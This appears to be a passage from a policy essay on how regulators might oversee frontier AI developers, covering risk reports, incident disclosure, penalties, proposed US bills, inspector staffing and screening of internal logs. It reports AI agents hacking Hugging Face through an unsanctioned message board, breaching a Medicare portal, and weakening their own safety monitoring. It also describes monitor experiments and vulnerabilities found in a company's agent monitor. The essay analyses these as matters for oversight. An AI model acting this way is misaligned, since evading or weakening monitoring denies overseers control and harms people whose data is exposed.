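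Informed readers reached different answers at first. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company had recently told investors only that it might "imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the change.

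In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argued in September that talk of auditing developers is premature. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A developer may also have trained a model to do well on the tests without making it safer.

The evidence in the companies' own reports can also be weak. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Staff impressions are a poor guide to the overall pace in any case. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated a speedup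 of about two times for the company.

### Nineteen published incidents

A machine learning model needs past cases to learn from. Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the best-known case, from July, agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

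Nineteen cases are far too few to train a useful model, and most of them happened in May or June. The list also has the same selective labelling problem as audit data, where unopened files have no labels, because an incident appears only if OpenAI noticed it and chose to publish it. A model trained on such lists would rate the developer that reports incidents most openly as the most dangerous. Ukraine's automated check has a similar flaw, since an official can fail it by honestly declaring a flat abroad.

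The cases are also the wrong kind of label for much of what a regulator wants to know, because they record what AI agents did. A regulator would also want examples of managers who hid a test result or released a model against their staff's advice, but there are few court judgments to take them from.

Even the Hugging Face case is hard to label. SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents were being tested, but on their hacking skills, so a lawyer could argue either that the hack meets the definition or that it doesn't.

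British MPs found the rules just as unclear. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked which reporting requirements apply to incidents like the Hugging Face hack and whether they are adequate. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed asking the companies whether they would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour and evaded safeguards. Voluntary reporting can be slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach".

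### Penalties in force and penalties proposed

SB 53 applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For them, the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so it is unlikely to change a decision about a profitable model. As a share of revenue, the EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as large, and the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

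Ordinary law may matter more than either. In November, the Los Angeles Times reports, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, developers will have a reason to keep better records of their precautions, whether or not a safety law requires them.

Three major proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

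| Bill | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and public reports, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would strengthen the analogy most, because it would replace consent with a right of access. The FRONTIER Act is further along. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described its audits and transparency reports.

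The bill has changed since then, which affects how many overseers there would be. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the earlier draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The July bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. That makes compliance more complicated for developers, but some oversight would remain even if the federal office did nothing.

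### Five developers and 634,000 declarations

Ukraine's anti-corruption agency needs a risk score because it receives about 650 declarations for every one it can fully verify. A regulator overseeing frontier AI developers doesn't need software to decide which company to look at first, because there are only roughly five, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

METR's assessment gives a rough idea of how many staff direct inspection would need. The assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Inspecting five developers in the same depth would take about 138 person-weeks, or three people working for a year. Inspecting them every quarter would take 12 people. METR examined only one question, so a regulator with ten such questions would need about 120 people. Brazil's federal comptroller has nearly ten times that many audit staff.

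The small number of developers is therefore a sound argument against using software to rank them. It also removes the need for an audit lottery, because every developer can expect a visit. The supply of people who can carry out inspections is what limits them. The same Institute points out that a legal requirement for a government test before each release would be effective only if the testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up. Few organisations have the skills, and they work for several clients. METR, for example, has run pilot assessments with five large developers and also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

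People disagree about who should employ the inspectors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, wants a competitive market of verifiers because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Capitol Releases published his statement with others supporting the FRONTIER Act. The Institute suggests that with so few developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The small number of developers does favour the Institute's position, because a verifier with five possible clients loses a fifth of its market by offending one of them, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient. A government inspector doesn't depend on developers for business, though it may have other problems.

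### Screening logs and code inside a company

Screening works better within a single AI developer than between developers, because there are few developers but each has a great many records. A developer's agents may carry out millions of tasks a week, its engineers change code all day, and its models undergo thousands of tests. An inspector, like an auditor with 10,000 contracts, has too many records to check them all.

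METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. One model carried out a task, and a second model reviewed its actions and flagged signs that it was also pursuing a different task. Accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. The researchers had set up the hidden tasks themselves, so they knew which records were bad and also avoided the shortage of labels. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, though, and a monitor that works today may fail against next year's agents. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out to measure how monitors' effectiveness changes with the models involved.

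Low base rates cause the same problem here as in procurement. Suppose AI agents complete 2 million tasks in a week and break a restriction in 200 of them. A monitor that catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other tasks would raise 160 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a restriction | 160 | 40 |
| Did not | About 2,000 | About 1,997,800 |

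Precision is about 7%, which means about 13 false alarms for every real one. A large company can check 2,160 alerts a week, particularly if another model reviews them first. But reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts without looking, as overloaded auditors do.

Watching agents is only part of the job, because people decide what to test, release and report. A tool could look for red flags in the records of those decisions too. These examples are hypothetical:

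| Record | Red flag | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Staff repeat a failed safety test until the model passes | Hiding a bad result | The first test was faulty |
| Code changes | Someone makes a monitor less sensitive just before a release | Avoiding a delay | Too many false alarms |
| Access logs | Many staff use a new model before its safety review | Skipping the review | A limited trial |
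| Incident files | Someone moves the date of discovery | Meeting a legal deadline | Correcting a typing error |

Software generates these records automatically, in a fixed format, with the time of each change, unlike safety frameworks. An inspector can also check many of the flags without having to decide how dangerous a model is.

The weakness is that the company would run the tool on itself, like the Charlotte police department with its model for predicting misconduct. Its managers could lower the monitor's sensitivity or leave out an embarrassing project. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected working systems, but METR has not verified this.

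Agents that write code can also interfere with the tool that monitors them. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Customs staff in Madagascar did something comparable when they withheld declarations from the outside company, but they had to do it by hand.

An outside inspector could reduce both problems without reading every log. The inspector would choose some records at random, plant a few known violations, and receive the monitor's alerts at the same time as the company. If the planted violations did not appear among the alerts, the inspector would know that something was wrong with the monitor or the records it received. The six METR staff at Anthropic would be well placed to try this if the company agreed.

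### Trackers, policy comparisons and lobbyists' visits

Outsiders have built a few tools that use what developers publish. The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, launched Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' policies and web pages. This is a sensible use of simple software, because a program can compare versions of a page far more reliably than a person can. The log makes it harder for a company that quietly deletes a promise to deny having made it, but it doesn't show whether the company was keeping the promise.

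Language models can also compare a document with a rule. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino et al., 2025) tests how well they do this, using 120 passages of technical documentation that a language model wrote about fictional AI systems. Legal experts marked whether each system broke particular articles of the EU AI Act. Such labels are cheap and avoid the bias of past investigations, but real companies' lawyers are likely to write less revealing documents than a model asked to invent a violation.

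Anthropic's August report shows the limit of comparing texts. The policy set a speed-up threshold of 2, and the public report gave a figure below that. A language model comparing the two, however capable, would have found nothing wrong. METR noticed the problem because it had the private version and the data behind it. Text comparison is therefore most useful for finding missing documents, deleted promises and contradictions between published statements, which a journalist or regulator can then ask about.

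Developers also try to influence the people who write the rules, and those contacts leave records that journalists can use. *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers' Positions on AI Rules*, by the Brazilian news organisation Aos Fatos, documents at least 83 visits by technology companies' lobbyists to the lower house between May and October 2025, while a commission was considering an AI bill. Brazil has no compulsory lobbying register, so the reporters listed the companies' lobbyists, got the building's entry records through the access-to-information law, and sorted the visits by office, date and company. They then compared the visits with what members said in hearings.

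The offices of fifteen commission members had received lobbyists. One member, Vitor Lippi, argued for lenient rules on the day OpenAI's head of policy for Latin America visited. Lippi's office replied that the meeting began at 5.30 pm, after the hearing, and did not affect his position. The method cannot establish the headline's claim that lobbying "shaped" positions, because companies also visit members who already agree with them, and the investigation did not report how members without such visits spoke. A fairer test would compare each member's statements before and after a first visit with those of members who received no visits.

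The entry records also omit video calls, meetings elsewhere and whatever a visitor does after passing the front desk. Still, the reporters did not need a developer's consent, because the records belong to the government. This is therefore upward oversight in the strict sense, applied to the legislators who will decide how to regulate AI. A public register listing the subject of each meeting would make the work much easier to automate.

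### A government with interests of its own

A government may also want things from the developers it oversees. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use the company's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

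The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

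That argument is hard to reconcile with safety regulation, because a safety regulator would normally want a developer to be able to correct a model that turned out to be dangerous. A military customer may see the same ability as a way for a supplier to interfere with its operations. Both concerns are legitimate, but the government weighing them would also be the buyer.

All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the same president as the Pentagon. A power to block dangerous models would protect the public if the regulator used it honestly, but the mere threat of a block could frighten a developer into dropping conditions that the government disliked. The Pentagon acted as a customer under laws on military supply, so the dispute does not show that a Commerce regulator would behave this way. Still, it shows that a developer could have good reason to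 fear giving its secrets to the government.

An overseer's interests can also make it too lenient. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to Britain's prime minister, was chair of ARIA, a public research funder, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. The science minister said officials learned of this on 31 July and agreed in August that Clifford could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company (McDonald, 2026). He resigned as chair on 6 September, four days after the job became public. ARIA does not regulate AI, so the case is weak evidence about inspections. But AI developers also want to hire the people who understand AI well enough to oversee them.

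Some protections from earlier cases would help. The law could bar inspectors from passing what they learn to the officials who buy AI, and require the regulator to give a court its reasons for blocking a model. But selective treatment would be harder to prove among AI developers than among Brazilian mayors. Suppose a regulator investigated one developer out of five, the one that had quarrelled with the government. A random choice would pick that developer one time in five, so no statistical test could separate bias from coincidence. Inspecting all five on the same timetable, with the same questions, would at least stop the regulator from choosing a target.
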